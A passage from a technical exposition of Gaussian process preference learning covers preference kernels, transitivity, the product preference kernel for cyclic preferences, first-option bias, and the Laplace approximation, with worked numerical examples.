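If a resembles c and b resembles d, the comparisons (a, b) and (c, d) should tend to have the same answer. The preference kernel has this similarity property because $k(a,c)$ and $k(b,d)$ are then large. The two options within each pair must also differ from each other, since otherwise the cross terms $k(a,d)$ and $k(b,c)$ are just as large and cancel them.

The anti-similarity property says that if a resembles d and b resembles c, the two comparisons should tend to have opposite answers. In this case, the large terms in the kernel are the ones with minus signs. For (A, B) and (D, C), the kernel gives $0.089 + 0.198 - 0.980 - 0.980 = -1.67$, a correlation of −0.97. A person who prefers the less sweet drink in one pair will probably prefer the less sweet drink in the other, regardless of which drink the question names first.

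Reversing a pair gives a correlation of exactly −1, because the covariance between $g(a, b)$ and $g(b, a)$ is $2k(a,b) - k(a,a) - k(b,b)$, the negative of the variance of each. Houlsby and colleagues point out that this ensures that the probabilities of the two possible answers add to one, because $\Phi(-g) = 1 - \Phi(g)$.

### Comparisons that share an option

Two comparisons can be correlated even if no two different options resemble each other. Suppose $k$ is 1 for an option with itself and 0 for any two different options. Every comparison then has variance 2, and the covariance between two comparisons depends only on which options they share.

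| First comparison | Second comparison | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | (a, d) | 1 | +0.5 |
| (a, b) | (c, b) | 1 | +0.5 |
| (a, b) | (c, a) | −1 | −0.5 |
| (a, b) | (b, d) | −1 | −0.5 |
| (a, b) | (c, d) | 0 | 0 |

A win for a over b is some evidence that b is poor and that a is good in general, which makes a win for a over d more likely. In feature space, three unrelated options form an equilateral triangle, so the edges representing a over b and a over d meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Four unrelated options form a regular tetrahedron, whose opposite edges are perpendicular, so two comparisons with no option in common have a similarity of 0.

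*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) proves a more general version of this pattern for competitions. Each competitor's traits are drawn independently from the same distribution. The log-odds that one competitor beats another can be any function of their traits that changes sign when the two swap positions. The log-odds of two matches then have correlation $\rho$ if the matches share one competitor in the same position, $-\rho$ if the shared competitor switches position, and 0 if they share no competitors.

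$\rho$ is the fraction of the variance in the log-odds that one competitor's average performance explains, and it always lies between 0 and 1/2. In rock-paper-scissors $\rho$ is zero, since each move does equally well on average. If the log-odds are a difference between two ratings, each rating contributes half the variance, so $\rho$ is 1/2. Strang and colleagues also prove the converse, that if $\rho$ is 1/2, the competition fits a set of ratings exactly. The 0.5 in the table therefore follows from assuming a utility function, and a model that allowed cycles would have a smaller value.

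### Near-duplicates

The variance of $g(a, b)$ is small when a and b are nearly the same, because $k(a,b)$ is then close to 1. The variance is 1.73 for A against B but only 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2) for A against C.

A comparison between near-duplicates mostly measures the slope of the utility function. Comparing C with A tests whether a person's utility rises with sweetness near position 0, and comparing D with B tests the same thing near position 2. The correlation between these two comparisons is −0.41 because functions with a length scale of 1 rise and fall, and one that is rising at 0 is more likely than not to be falling at 2. The squared exponential kernel has no built-in tendency for more of a feature to be better everywhere or worse everywhere.

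### Transitivity

The definition of $g$ implies that

$$g(a, b) + g(b, c) = f(a) - f(b) + f(b) - f(c) = g(a, c).$$

If $g(a,b)$ and $g(b,c)$ are both positive, then $g(a,c)$ must be positive too, so no function from this prior can represent a preference for a over b, b over c and c over a. Benavoli and Azzimonti show the same thing with the covariance matrix of the three comparisons, which has rank 2, so any two of the values determine the third.

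Conversely, any preference function $g$ that satisfies this equation for every three options comes from a utility function. We can pick any option $o$ as a reference and define $f(a) = g(a, o)$. Then $f(a) - f(b) = g(a, o) + g(o, b) = g(a, b)$. For competitions where not every pair meets, Strang and colleagues prove the corresponding result that ratings exist exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of matches.

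This is a much stronger condition than the absence of cycles. In an example from Strang and colleagues, A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C 51% of the time. There is no cycle, because the favourite in each pair fits the ranking A, B, C. But under the logistic formula the odds must multiply, so A should beat C with odds of $99 \times 99$ to 1, or about 99.99% of the time. A model built on the preference kernel can't reproduce all three rates, however much data it has.

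The answers can still form a cycle because each includes noise. If a person likes three options equally, the three comparisons have eight equally likely sets of answers, two of which are cycles. Kernels that drop the additive rule treat some cycles as real preferences rather than noise.

### The probability that two answers agree

Noise in the answers weakens the link between two comparisons, so their correlation alone is not a prediction. For a single observed answer, an exact formula gives the strength of the link that remains.

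A probability of $\Phi(g)$ is the same as the probability that $g + e$ is positive, where $e$ is a standard Gaussian variable. So let $M_1 = g(a, b) + e_1$ and $M_2 = g(c, d) + e_2$, with independent noise. If the two prior variances are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the variances of $M_1$ and $M_2$ are $1 + v_1$ and $1 + v_2$. The noise doesn't change the covariance between them, so their correlation is

$$r = \frac{k(a,c) + k(b,d) - k(a,d) - k(b,c)}{\sqrt{(1 + v_1)(1 + v_2)}}.$$

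Dividing each $M$ by its standard deviation, we can write the first as $Z_1$ and the second as $r Z_1 + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, Z_2$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The point $(Z_1, Z_2)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The first answer is "yes" when the point falls in one half of the plane, which covers 180 degrees. The second is "yes" when it falls in another half, rotated from the first by $\arccos r$. The two halves overlap in a wedge of $180° - \arccos r$, or $90° + \arcsin r$. Dividing by 180 degrees, and writing the angle in radians, gives

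$$P(\text{second answer is yes} \mid \text{first answer is yes}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

For (A, B) and (C, D), $r = 1.67 / 2.73 = 0.613$. The arcsine of 0.613 is 0.660 radians, so the probability is $0.5 + 0.660/\pi = 0.71$. The table shows how a single answer in favour of A over B changes other predictions, which all started at 0.50.

| Next comparison | Covariance with (A, B) | Correlation with (A, B) | Probability of "yes" |
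|---|---|---|---|
| A over B again | 1.73 | 1 | 0.72 |
| C over D | 1.67 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| A over C | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| D over C | −1.67 | −0.97 | 0.29 |
| B over A | −1.73 | −1 | 0.28 |

The prediction for C over D is almost as strong as the prediction for the question the person just answered. Both are well below 1 because a single answer is noisy. With no noise, the prediction for C over D would be 0.92. The earlier calculation with the same four options used $\sigma = 0.5$, which makes the noise variance 0.5 instead of 1, and with that value the formula again gives 0.77.

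The row for A over C shows why the covariance matters as well as the correlation. Its correlation of 0.31 is not negligible, but the gap between A and C is so small that the noise in the next answer mostly hides it.

Counting rankings confirms the formula in one case. For three unrelated options without noise, all six rankings are equally likely. Three of them put a above b, and two of those three also put a above d, so the probability that a beats d, given that a beats b, is 2/3. The formula gives the same value, because $r = 1/2$ and $\arcsin(1/2) = \pi/6$. With the noise included, $r$ falls to 1/3 and the probability to 0.61.

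Researchers could also use the formula to estimate the noise. Suppose people repeat their earlier answer 80% of the time when they see the same question again. Then $\arcsin r = 0.3\pi$, so $r = 0.81$, and the prior variance of the utility difference is about 4.2 times the noise variance. This assumes the noise is independent each time, so people who remember their first answer would seem less noisy than they are.

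### When the features leave something out

The kernel can only compare options by the features it receives. In the example, the only feature is sweetness. Suppose C is the only one of the four drinks that contains alcohol, and the person never drinks alcohol. After one answer in favour of A over B, the model would still give C a 71% chance of being chosen over D. More answers like this would make the mistake worse, because each would raise the predicted utility of C.

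If two options have identical features, the variance of $g$ for that pair is zero, so the predicted probability is exactly 0.50, however many times the person chooses one over the other.

A partial remedy is to give every option a private utility by adding a constant $s^2$ to $k(a, a)$ but not to $k(a, b)$ for different options. This has the same mathematical form as the shared noise variable in Benavoli and Azzimonti's home-temperature model, but here it represents a real preference. With $s^2 = 0.5$, the prediction for C over D falls from 0.71 to 0.65, since A and C might now differ in ways their sweetness doesn't show. The difference in utility between two options with identical features now has a variance of 1, and a single answer comparing them raises the prediction for the same question to 0.67.

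This makes the model more cautious and lets it learn exceptions one at a time. It still can't predict that the person will refuse the next alcoholic drink unless alcohol is one of the features.

### When one of two similar options is plainly better

Another failure occurs even when the features are complete. Nearly everyone would choose a holiday with $20 in cash over the same holiday without it. But the two options are almost identical, so the preference kernel gives each a probability close to one half of being chosen.

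We can describe each holiday by its type and the cash that comes with it, and use the squared exponential kernel with a length scale of $100 for cash. A difference of $20 is then 0.2 length scales, the same as the distance between A and C, so the prior standard deviation of the utility gap is 0.2. A person who takes the cash 95% of the time must have a gap of $g = 1.64$, because $\Phi(1.64) = 0.95$. That is more than eight standard deviations from zero, so the prior practically rules it out. Even after the person has chosen the cash ten times in a row, the predicted probability that they will choose it again is 0.60.

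Raising the variance of all utilities together would be a crude solution. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) includes a scale parameter that controls this variance and therefore how certain the predicted answers can be. But the gap for the $20 would need about 44 times as much variance to match the gap between A and B. Multiplying the variance of every utility by that much would make people seem almost free of error in other comparisons. For two holidays as different as A and B, the predicted chance that they pick the one they really prefer would be 96%, up from 79%.

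Shortening the length scale for cash alone is more precise, and automatic relevance determination lets us do this. If we set the length scale for cash to $10 and leave the one for the type of holiday at 1, the $20 difference is two length scales. The kernel value for the two options falls from 0.980 to 0.135, and the variance of the gap rises from 0.04 to 1.73, so a gap of 1.64 is only 1.25 standard deviations from zero. After ten choices in favour of the cash, the predicted probability of an eleventh is 0.94. Comparisons between different holidays with the same amount of cash are unaffected.

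The usual fitting procedure can find this solution from the data alone. Ten straight choices of the cash are about 60 times as probable under the short length scale as under the long one, so the procedure would favour the short one. But the data have to include comparisons of this kind. If people compare only very different holidays, their answers reveal little about how much $20 matters.

A drawback of the short length scale is that it makes different amounts of cash nearly unrelated to each other. After one answer in favour of $20 over nothing, the model gives $50 only a 40% chance of being preferred to $20. This happens because two comparisons are negatively correlated when their shared option changes sides. The win suggests that $20 is a good amount, so $20 should beat other amounts. The answer also provides little information about cash on a different holiday.

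We can describe money better by assuming that its value rises steadily. To do this, we add a linear term $\tau^2 m_a m_b$ to the base kernel, where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the amounts of cash. This adds $\tau^2 (m_a - m_b)(m_c - m_d)$ to the preference kernel, by the feature-difference formula. The added term is positive whenever the first option has more cash in both comparisons, whatever the holidays are. The table compares the three kernels after one answer in favour of the holiday with $20 over the same holiday without it. For the last column, we keep the $100 length scale and set $\tau$ to 6.5 per $100, so that the variance of the $20 gap is again 1.73.

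| Next comparison | Length scale $100 | Length scale $10 | Length scale $100 plus linear term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| $50 over $20, same holiday | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| $20 over nothing, on a holiday two length scales away | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

A shorter length scale therefore corrects the prediction for the original pair, but the linear term also generalizes the preference to other amounts and other holidays. The linear term implies that each extra unit adds the same value, which is reasonable for small sums of money but not for sweetness.

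Correlated noise can also make answers reliable when the utility gap is small, because it cancels when two options are alike. Before the first answer, neither correlated noise nor any of these kernels predicts which option the person will choose. With a prior mean of zero, the probability starts at 0.50, even when one option is free money. Anyone who is sure of the direction in advance can put it in the prior mean. If the mean utility rises by 8 for every $100, the mean of $g$ for the $20 comparison is 1.6, and under the original kernel with its $100 length scale, the predicted probability that the person takes the cash starts at 0.94.

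## Kernels that allow cyclic preferences

Every function that the preference kernel allows is a difference of two utilities, so the preferences it describes always fit a ranking, but a person's real preferences might not. Suppose hotel A costs $160 a night, B is slightly worse and costs $130, and C is slightly worse again and costs $100. A traveller who ignores price differences under $50 chooses on quality, preferring A to B and B to C. But A costs $60 more than C, so the traveller chooses between those two on price and prefers C to A.

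No utility function can represent this cycle, because it would need $f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A)$. If the traveller answers each of the three questions ten times, always the same way, the best-fitting utilities are all equal. A utility model then predicts 50% for every question and treats thirty consistent answers as noise.

### Where cycles come from

In the hotel example, quality matters in two of the comparisons and price in the third. Chau and colleagues likewise explain, more generally, that something in the description of C may affect how a person compares it with A but not with B. Counting advantages can also produce a cycle. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes an experiment with health options that differ in the risk of immediate death, the extra years of life and the days of migraine each week. The researchers chose the values so that anyone who always picks the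 option better on more of these three attributes will choose in a cycle.

Contests can be cyclic too. Strang and colleagues describe a cycle among male side-blotched lizards. Large orange-throated males usually defeat blue-throated ones, which defeat small yellow-throated ones. The yellow-throated males resemble females and defeat the orange-throated males by sneaking into their territories.

Researchers disagree about how often people have truly cyclic preferences. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) reports that some experimental conditions produce consistent and predictable cycles. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, reconsiders those data and argues that unambiguous evidence of cycles is still lacking. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries for which cycles can be the most common pattern,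 even after considering noisy but transitive choice as an explanation.

Some cycles are certainly mistakes. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, people compared their own motives in pairs, and 8% of the 2,223 sets of three comparisons were inconsistent. The participants were also inconsistent 2.6% of the time about age, height and weight, which can't form real cycles. Lasting cycles are probably uncommon in everyday choices, though a researcher can produce them by choosing the options carefully.

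A utility function can also fail to fit preferences that contain no cycle, as in the earlier example with winning rates of 99% for A over B, 99% for B over C and only 51% for A over C. The log-odds of the three results are 4.60, 4.60 and 0.04. Their sum around the triangle from A to B to C and back to A is $4.60 + 4.60 - 0.04 = 9.15$ (before rounding), whereas differences in utility would add up to zero. We can assign a third of this total, 3.05, to each side as a cyclic part. The remainder fits a utility function that puts A 1.55 above B and B 1.55 above C.

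Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split preferences among any number of options into a part explained by utilities and a cyclic part, and this split is always unique. In their account, the cyclic part produces an actual cycle only when it is large enough to outweigh the utilities.

### Making a kernel antisymmetric

To allow a cyclic part, we can start with a random function $h(a, b)$ on ordered pairs, with any valid kernel $K$, and subtract its value for the reversed pair:

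$$g(a, b) = \frac{h(a, b) - h(b, a)}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Swapping a and b changes the sign of $g$, so $g$ is antisymmetric whatever $h$ was. Its covariance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[K(ab, cd) - K(ab, dc) - K(ba, cd) + K(ba, dc)\big],$$

where $K(ab, cd)$ is short for the kernel between the pairs (a, b) and (c, d).

Suppose $K(ab, cd) = k(a, c)$, which ignores the second option in each pair. The formula then gives half the preference kernel, as Pahikkala, Viljanen and colleagues (2015) note in *Spectral Analysis of Symmetric and Anti-Symmetric Pairwise Kernels*, up to a constant factor. If we instead choose $K(ab, cd) = k(a, c)\,k(b, d)$, which depends on both options, the result is the product preference kernel:

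$$k(a, c)\,k(b, d) - k(a, d)\,k(b, c).$$

Pahikkala, Waegeman and colleagues introduced this kernel in 2010 and included sports among their examples. *A kernel-based framework for learning graded relations from data* (Waegeman, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2011) incorporated it into a broader method for learning relations between pairs of objects. Chau and colleagues, who call it the generalised preferential kernel, believe they were the first to use it in a Gaussian process.

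For the four drinks A, B, C and D at positions 0, 2, 0.2 and 2.2, the covariance between (A, B) and (C, D) is $0.980 \times 0.980 - 0.089 \times 0.198 = 0.94$. The variance of each comparison is $1 - 0.135^2 = 0.98$, so the correlation is 0.96. Reversing one of the pairs changes it to −0.96. The preference kernel gives almost the same correlations, 0.97 and −0.97.

### Both options have to match

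The two kernels differ when two comparisons match in only one option. Suppose a, b and d are unrelated, so that $k$ is zero between any two of them. The product preference kernel for (a, b) and (a, d) is then $1 \times 0 - 0 \times 0 = 0$, whereas the preference kernel gives a correlation of 0.5.

We add a fifth drink, E, to show the effect on predictions. It is at position 10, too far from the others to resemble any of them. The table shows the predictions after one answer in favour of A over B. We multiply the product preference kernel by 1.76 here so that both kernels give the comparison of A with B the same variance.

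| Next comparison | Preference kernel | Product preference kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A over B again | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C over D | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| D over C | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| A over E | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| E over B | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The product preference kernel does not represent how good an option is in general. If A beats ten unrelated options, the preference kernel (with a variance of 1 for each utility) gives A an 87% chance of beating an eleventh, while the product preference kernel leaves the chance at 50%.

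This same independence lets the model learn cycles. If three hotels are unrelated, each of the three comparisons has its own $g$, with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability $\Phi(g)$ is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and after $n$ identical answers the predicted chance of another is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten answers to each question, the model predicts each step of the traveller's cycle with probability 0.92. It would also predict a similar cycle among three hotels that closely resemble these.

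In feature space, the preference kernel represents a comparison as an arrow from one option's point to the other's, while the product preference kernel represents it as the parallelogram whose sides run from the origin to the two points. The comparison's variance is the parallelogram's squared area, and two comparisons are strongly correlated when their parallelograms lie in nearly the same plane. The parallelograms for a with b and a with d share a side, but if the three options are unrelated, the parallelograms are at right angles and the comparisons are uncorrelated.

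### How cyclic the prior is

Ten unrelated options have 45 possible pairwise comparisons. Nine numbers describe the utility part, since the zero point is arbitrary, and another 36 describe the cyclic part. The product preference kernel gives all 45 numbers the same variance, so on average 80% of the total squared strength of preference is cyclic. This is a strange starting assumption if we expect people's preferences to be mostly rankable.

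A small change to the base kernel can correct this. If we add a constant $c$ to every value of $k$, the product preference kernel becomes

$$k(a,c)\,k(b,d) - k(a,d)\,k(b,c) + c\,\big[k(a,c) + k(b,d) - k(a,d) - k(b,c)\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the preference kernel. The preference function is now the sum of a utility difference and a more general antisymmetric function, and $c$ controls the balance between them. With $c = 1$, two otherwise unrelated comparisons that share an option have a correlation of 1/3. By Strang and colleagues' formula, the cyclic share for ten unrelated options then falls to 27%. An option that has beaten ten others now has an 83% chance of beating an eleventh. We could fit $c$ to the data like any other hyperparameter.

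The prior also expects fewer cycles among similar options, even without the constant. For three evenly spaced options on a line, the probability of a cycle in the underlying preferences has an exact formula:

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin r_1 + \arcsin r_2 + \arcsin r_3}{2\pi},$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the correlations between the values of $g(a,b)$, $g(b,c)$ and $g(c,a)$.

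| Distance between neighbours, in length scales | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 21% |
| Very large | 25% |

When options are close together, $g(a, b)$ is roughly proportional to the distance from a to b, which is itself a difference in utility. Cycles are therefore likely only among options that differ a lot.

### What the kernel can represent

Waegeman and colleagues proved that the product preference kernel can approximate any continuous antisymmetric preference function, cyclic or not, as closely as we like if its base kernel is universal. A kernel is universal if it can approximate any continuous function of a single option as closely as we like, as the squared exponential kernel can.

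Their proof requires the options to lie in a closed and bounded region. Chau and colleagues extended the result to unbounded features, under a corresponding condition on the base kernel. This extension covers preference functions that approach zero as the options become more extreme.

If the base kernel doesn't meet this condition, the resulting kernel may represent few preferences or none. For example, if each option has a single feature $x$ and the base kernel is linear, $k(a, b) = x_a x_b$, the two products in the formula are equal, so the resulting kernel is zero everywhere and can't represent any preference. With two features, $x$ and $y$, the linear kernel allows only multiples of $x_a y_b - y_a x_b$. This form can represent rock-paper-scissors when the three options are evenly spaced around a circle, but it can't represent most ordinary rankings. Some language-model preference models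 that allow cycles use the same form.

Waegeman and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees only that a good approximation exists, not that a given set of comparisons will be enough to find it.

### Joining the features of two options

An ordinary classifier trained on the joined features of both options also avoids assuming a utility function. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) use one to search for the best option through pairwise comparisons. Their simulated answers come from a utility function, but their Gaussian process doesn't assume one. Nothing in the model ensures that swapping the two options reverses the predicted preference. Joining the features also doubles the number of inputs, which they list as a limitation.

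The workaround described earlier, training on both orders with opposite answers, corrects this. With this workaround, after one answer favouring A over B, the classifier gives C a 66% chance of beating D and D a 34% chance of beating C.

The product preference kernel, without rescaling, also gives 66% and 34%. The two methods agree closely because they have the same most probable function. Replacing $h(a, b)$ with $-h(b, a)$ leaves the doubled data set and the prior unchanged, so the single most probable $h$ must be antisymmetric. For antisymmetric functions, entering each comparison twice doubles the weight of the data. The joined kernel also doubles the penalty on large values of $h$, because it gives these functions half the variance that the product preference kernel does. The balance between data and prior is therefore the same in both methods.

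The two methods predict the same winner for every pair when they have the same length scale and use an approximation centred on the most probable function. The product preference kernel uses half as many training examples.

### Bias towards the option shown first

We can split any function of an ordered pair into a symmetric part, which stays the same when the options swap places, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign:

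$$h(a, b) = \frac{h(a, b) + h(b, a)}{2} + \frac{h(a, b) - h(b, a)}{2}.$$

The kernel of $h$ splits in a similar way. Pahikkala and colleagues give the formulas for the kernels of the two parts:

$$K_S = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[K(ab,cd) + K(ab,dc) + K(ba,cd) + K(ba,dc)\big],$$

$$K_A = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[K(ab,cd) - K(ab,dc) - K(ba,cd) + K(ba,dc)\big].$$

These add up to the original kernel exactly when reversing both pairs leaves $K$ unchanged. Otherwise the two parts of $h$ are correlated, and the original kernel also includes the covariance between them.

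The joined-features kernel $k(a,c)\,k(b,d)$ is exactly the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. Between (A, B) and (C, D), the symmetric part is 0.49 and the antisymmetric part is 0.47, for a total of 0.96. Between (A, B) and (D, C), the symmetric part is still 0.49 but the antisymmetric part is −0.47, so the total is only 0.02. This is why the ordinary classifier treats a reversed comparison as almost unrelated to the original.

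The kernel's symmetric part is unnecessary for modeling pure preferences. Pahikkala and colleagues prove that removing it never increases the kernel's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent patterns the model can fit. The effective dimension affects how much noise in the answers changes the predictions.

But the symmetric part is useful if people tend to choose whichever option they see first. Let $s(a, b)$ be a symmetric function, and suppose that a person shown a first and b second picks a with probability

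$$\Phi\big(g(a, b) + s(a, b)\big).$$

If $g(a, b) = 0.5$ and $s(a, b) = 0.3$, the person picks $a$ 79% of the time when it comes first and 58% of the time when it comes second. The bias can vary between pairs and might be larger when the options are hard to compare.

The model can learn the bias only if the data record which option came first in each comparison. Entering every comparison in both orders removes that information. A model with no symmetric part can still learn preferences if the order is random, because the bias then acts like extra noise. But if some options usually come first, the model will attribute part of the advantage they get from being first to preference.

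### Simulations with several utility functions

Chau and colleagues first tested the product preference kernel on simulated data. Each simulation divided 30 items, each with five features, into one, two or five hidden groups. A different utility function decided the comparisons for each pair of groups, which produced cycles. The features carried some information about the groups. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the comparisons, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times.

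As the number of groups increased, the utility model's accuracy fell sharply, while the product preference kernel and an ordinary Gaussian process trained on both orders of each pair stayed fairly stable. With only one group, the data were perfectly rankable, and the utility model was the most accurate when comparisons were sparse. Its stronger assumption was correct in that case and let it use each comparison to learn about more pairs.

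### Tests on contests, matches and citations

They then tried four real data sets, again with 20 random splits. The chameleon data came from 104 contests among 35 males, and the flat lizard data from 100 contests among 77 males. The football data covered 19 seasons of the National Football League, with a separate model for each season. The last set contained 1,000 citations among 1,025 computer science papers on the arXiv preprint server, and the task was to predict which of two papers cited the other. The table gives the proportion of test comparisons that each model predicted correctly.

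| Data set | Product preference kernel | Utility model | Gaussian process, both orders | Logistic regression, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleons | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Flat lizards | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Football | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| arXiv citations | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The product preference kernel beat the utility model on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the flat lizard dataset. Chau and colleagues conclude that preferences that don't fit a ranking are common in real data, but the results support this less strongly than they seem to.

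Logistic regression gives each feature one weight for the first option and another for the second. Training on each pair in both orders makes the second set of weights the negative of the first, so the model predicts a winner by comparing weighted sums of the two options' features. These sums are utilities, so logistic regression also assumes a ranking. It still reached 0.71 on the chameleons and 0.65 on football, while the Gaussian process utility model scored 0.51 on both, barely better than chance. Those low scores are probably due more to a poor choice of kernel or a badly fitted length scale than to cycles in the data.

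The citation result doesn't require any cycles among the papers. Papers almost always cite earlier papers, so the direction of a citation mostly follows the order of publication, which is a ranking. The models were given only the words in each title and abstract, not the dates, and the product preference kernel may have found combinations of topics that help predict the direction.

Chau and colleagues also use the clustering coefficient of each network as a rough measure of how far the data depart from a ranking. The coefficient measures how often two opponents of the same contestant have also met each other, regardless of who won, so even a perfectly ranked tournament where everyone plays everyone would score high.

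The ordinary Gaussian process trained on both orders can also represent cycles, so they don't explain the advantage over it either. With the same length scale, both models would have the same most probable function, so the gap must come from how each was fitted or approximated. The animal data sets are also small, with only about 30 contests in each test set. The 20 splits reused the same contests, so the tests overstate the significance of the differences.

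The experiments show that the product preference kernel can predict well when nobody knows whether a ranking exists. They provide little evidence about how often human preferences form cycles, because none of the four data sets records people's stated preferences.

### Clusters of comparable items

Sometimes items can be ranked within groups but not between them. A shopper may have clear preferences among laptops and among kettles, but no meaningful preference between a laptop and a kettle. A single utility function can't represent this, because if one laptop has higher utility than another, they can't both have the same utility as a given kettle.

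Chau and colleagues use the product preference kernel to find such groups, which they call clusters of comparable items. They write the predicted values of $g$ for all pairs of items as a matrix $G$. If there are $L$ groups and no preferences between groups, then

$$G = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(\mathbf{f}_l \mathbf{1}_l^\top - \mathbf{1}_l \mathbf{f}_l^\top\right),$$

where $\mathbf{f}_l$ lists the utilities in group $l$ (with zeros for other items) and $\mathbf{1}_l$ has a 1 for each member of the group and a 0 for everything else. Each group contributes two columns' worth of information, so the matrix has rank at most $2L$. The method estimates $G$ from the comparisons, extracts its $2L$ strongest patterns with a singular value decomposition, and sorts the items into groups with a standard clustering algorithm.

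In simulations with 30 items in two or three groups, where comparisons between items from different groups were decided by coin toss, this method on average placed more items in the correct group than two alternatives. When most pairs had been compared, applying the same decomposition directly to the raw results worked about as well, because the model had few missing comparisons to fill in.

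## Computing the posterior

The prior is Gaussian for any kernel, but the posterior isn't, because each comparison multiplies the prior by $\Phi(g)$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and so isn't a Gaussian curve. A direct measurement of a utility would multiply the prior by a Gaussian curve, and the posterior would be Gaussian because the product of two Gaussians is Gaussian.

The first answer removes half of the prior's total probability. The prior gives a function $f$ and its mirror image $-f$ the same probability, and an answer that keeps a share $\Phi(g)$ of the first keeps $\Phi(-g) = 1 - \Phi(g)$ of the second. Here $g$ is the difference in utility under $f$ between the chosen and rejected items, divided by the noise scale. Without noise, the answer removes every function that gives the rejected item the higher utility, whereas noise lets these functions keep some of their probability.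 Either way, the posterior is skewed, and after many answers it cannot be integrated analytically.

### The Laplace approximation

Chu and Ghahramani's solution is to find the peak of the posterior and fit a Gaussian there. For $n$ distinct options with prior covariance matrix $K$, the peak is the vector of utilities that minimises

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \Phi(z_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{f}^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{f}, \qquad z_i = \frac{f(v_i) - f(u_i)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}.$$

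The first term penalises utilities that make the answers improbable, and the second penalises utilities that are improbable under the prior. Chu and Ghahramani prove that $S$ is convex, so Newton's method can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. At the minimum, $\hat{\mathbf{f}} = K\boldsymbol{\beta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood.

The width of the fitted Gaussian depends on how sharply $S$ curves at its minimum. Write $\psi(z) = \phi(z)/\Phi(z)$, where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density. Comparison $i$ contributes curvature

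$$\omega_i = \frac{\psi(z_i)\,\big(\psi(z_i) + z_i\big)}{2\sigma^2}$$

along the difference between its two utilities. It adds $\omega_i$ to the diagonal entries for $v_i$ and $u_i$ in a matrix $\Lambda$, and subtracts it from the two entries that link them. The approximate posterior has mean $\hat{\mathbf{f}}$ and covariance $(K^{-1} + \Lambda)^{-1}$.

If $2\sigma^2 = 1$, the curvature is 0.64 when the fitted utilities are equal. When they differ by 2, it is 0.11 if the answer favors the item with the higher utility and 0.89 if it favors the other item. An answer to which the model already assigned high probability therefore reduces the posterior uncertainty very little.

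The same quantities give an approximate evidence, the probability of all the answers under a given length scale and noise level:

$$P(\text{data}) \approx e^{-S(\hat{\mathbf{f}})}\; |I + K\Lambda|^{-1/2}.$$

The first factor is larger when plausible utilities fit the answers well. The second is smaller when the prior is flexible and the answers narrow it down a lot, which discourages overfitting. Chu and Ghahramani derive the gradient of this formula, so a standard optimiser can adjust many length scales at once.

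### One answer by hand

A single answer is simple enough to check the approximation. Take drinks A and B, whose utility difference $g$ has prior variance $v = 1.73$, and suppose the person prefers A under the likelihood $\Phi(g)$. As before, we learn only that the noisy margin $M = g + e$, with variance $1 + v = 2.73$, is positive, so the exact posterior mean and variance of $g$ are

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{v}{\sqrt{1+v}} = 0.798 \times \frac{1.73}{1.652} = 0.84, \qquad v - \frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{v^2}{1+v} = 1.73 - 0.70 = 1.03.$$

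For the Laplace approximation, we minimise $-\ln\Phi(g) + g^2/(2v)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $g = v\,\psi(g)$, whose solution is $g = 0.707$, where $\psi(g) = 0.409$. The curvature of the negative log likelihood there is $0.409 \times (0.409 + 0.707) = 0.456$. Adding the prior precision, $1/1.73 = 0.578$, gives 1.034, so the approximate variance is $1/1.034 = 0.97$.

The predicted chance that the person gives the same answer again is $\Phi(0.707/\sqrt{1.97}) = 0.69$. The arcsine formula for two answers gives the exact value, 0.72.

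The Laplace approximation predicts probabilities too close to one half because the posterior is skewed. The answer to a comparison removes most of the left side of the bell curve and leaves a longer tail on the right, which pulls the mean above the peak. Laplace centres its Gaussian on the peak, so it underestimates the gap between the two items. Its variance is also slightly too small, which raises the prediction, but by much less than the misplaced centre lowers it.

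The error becomes serious when people answer reliably. If $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise variance in the difference falls from 1 to 0.02. The exact mean of the gap rises to 1.04, while the Laplace estimate drops to 0.33. The exact probability of getting the same answer again is 0.95, but Laplace gives 0.73. As the noise goes to zero, the posterior approaches the right half of a bell curve centered at zero, so the Laplace estimate of the gap also goes to zero.

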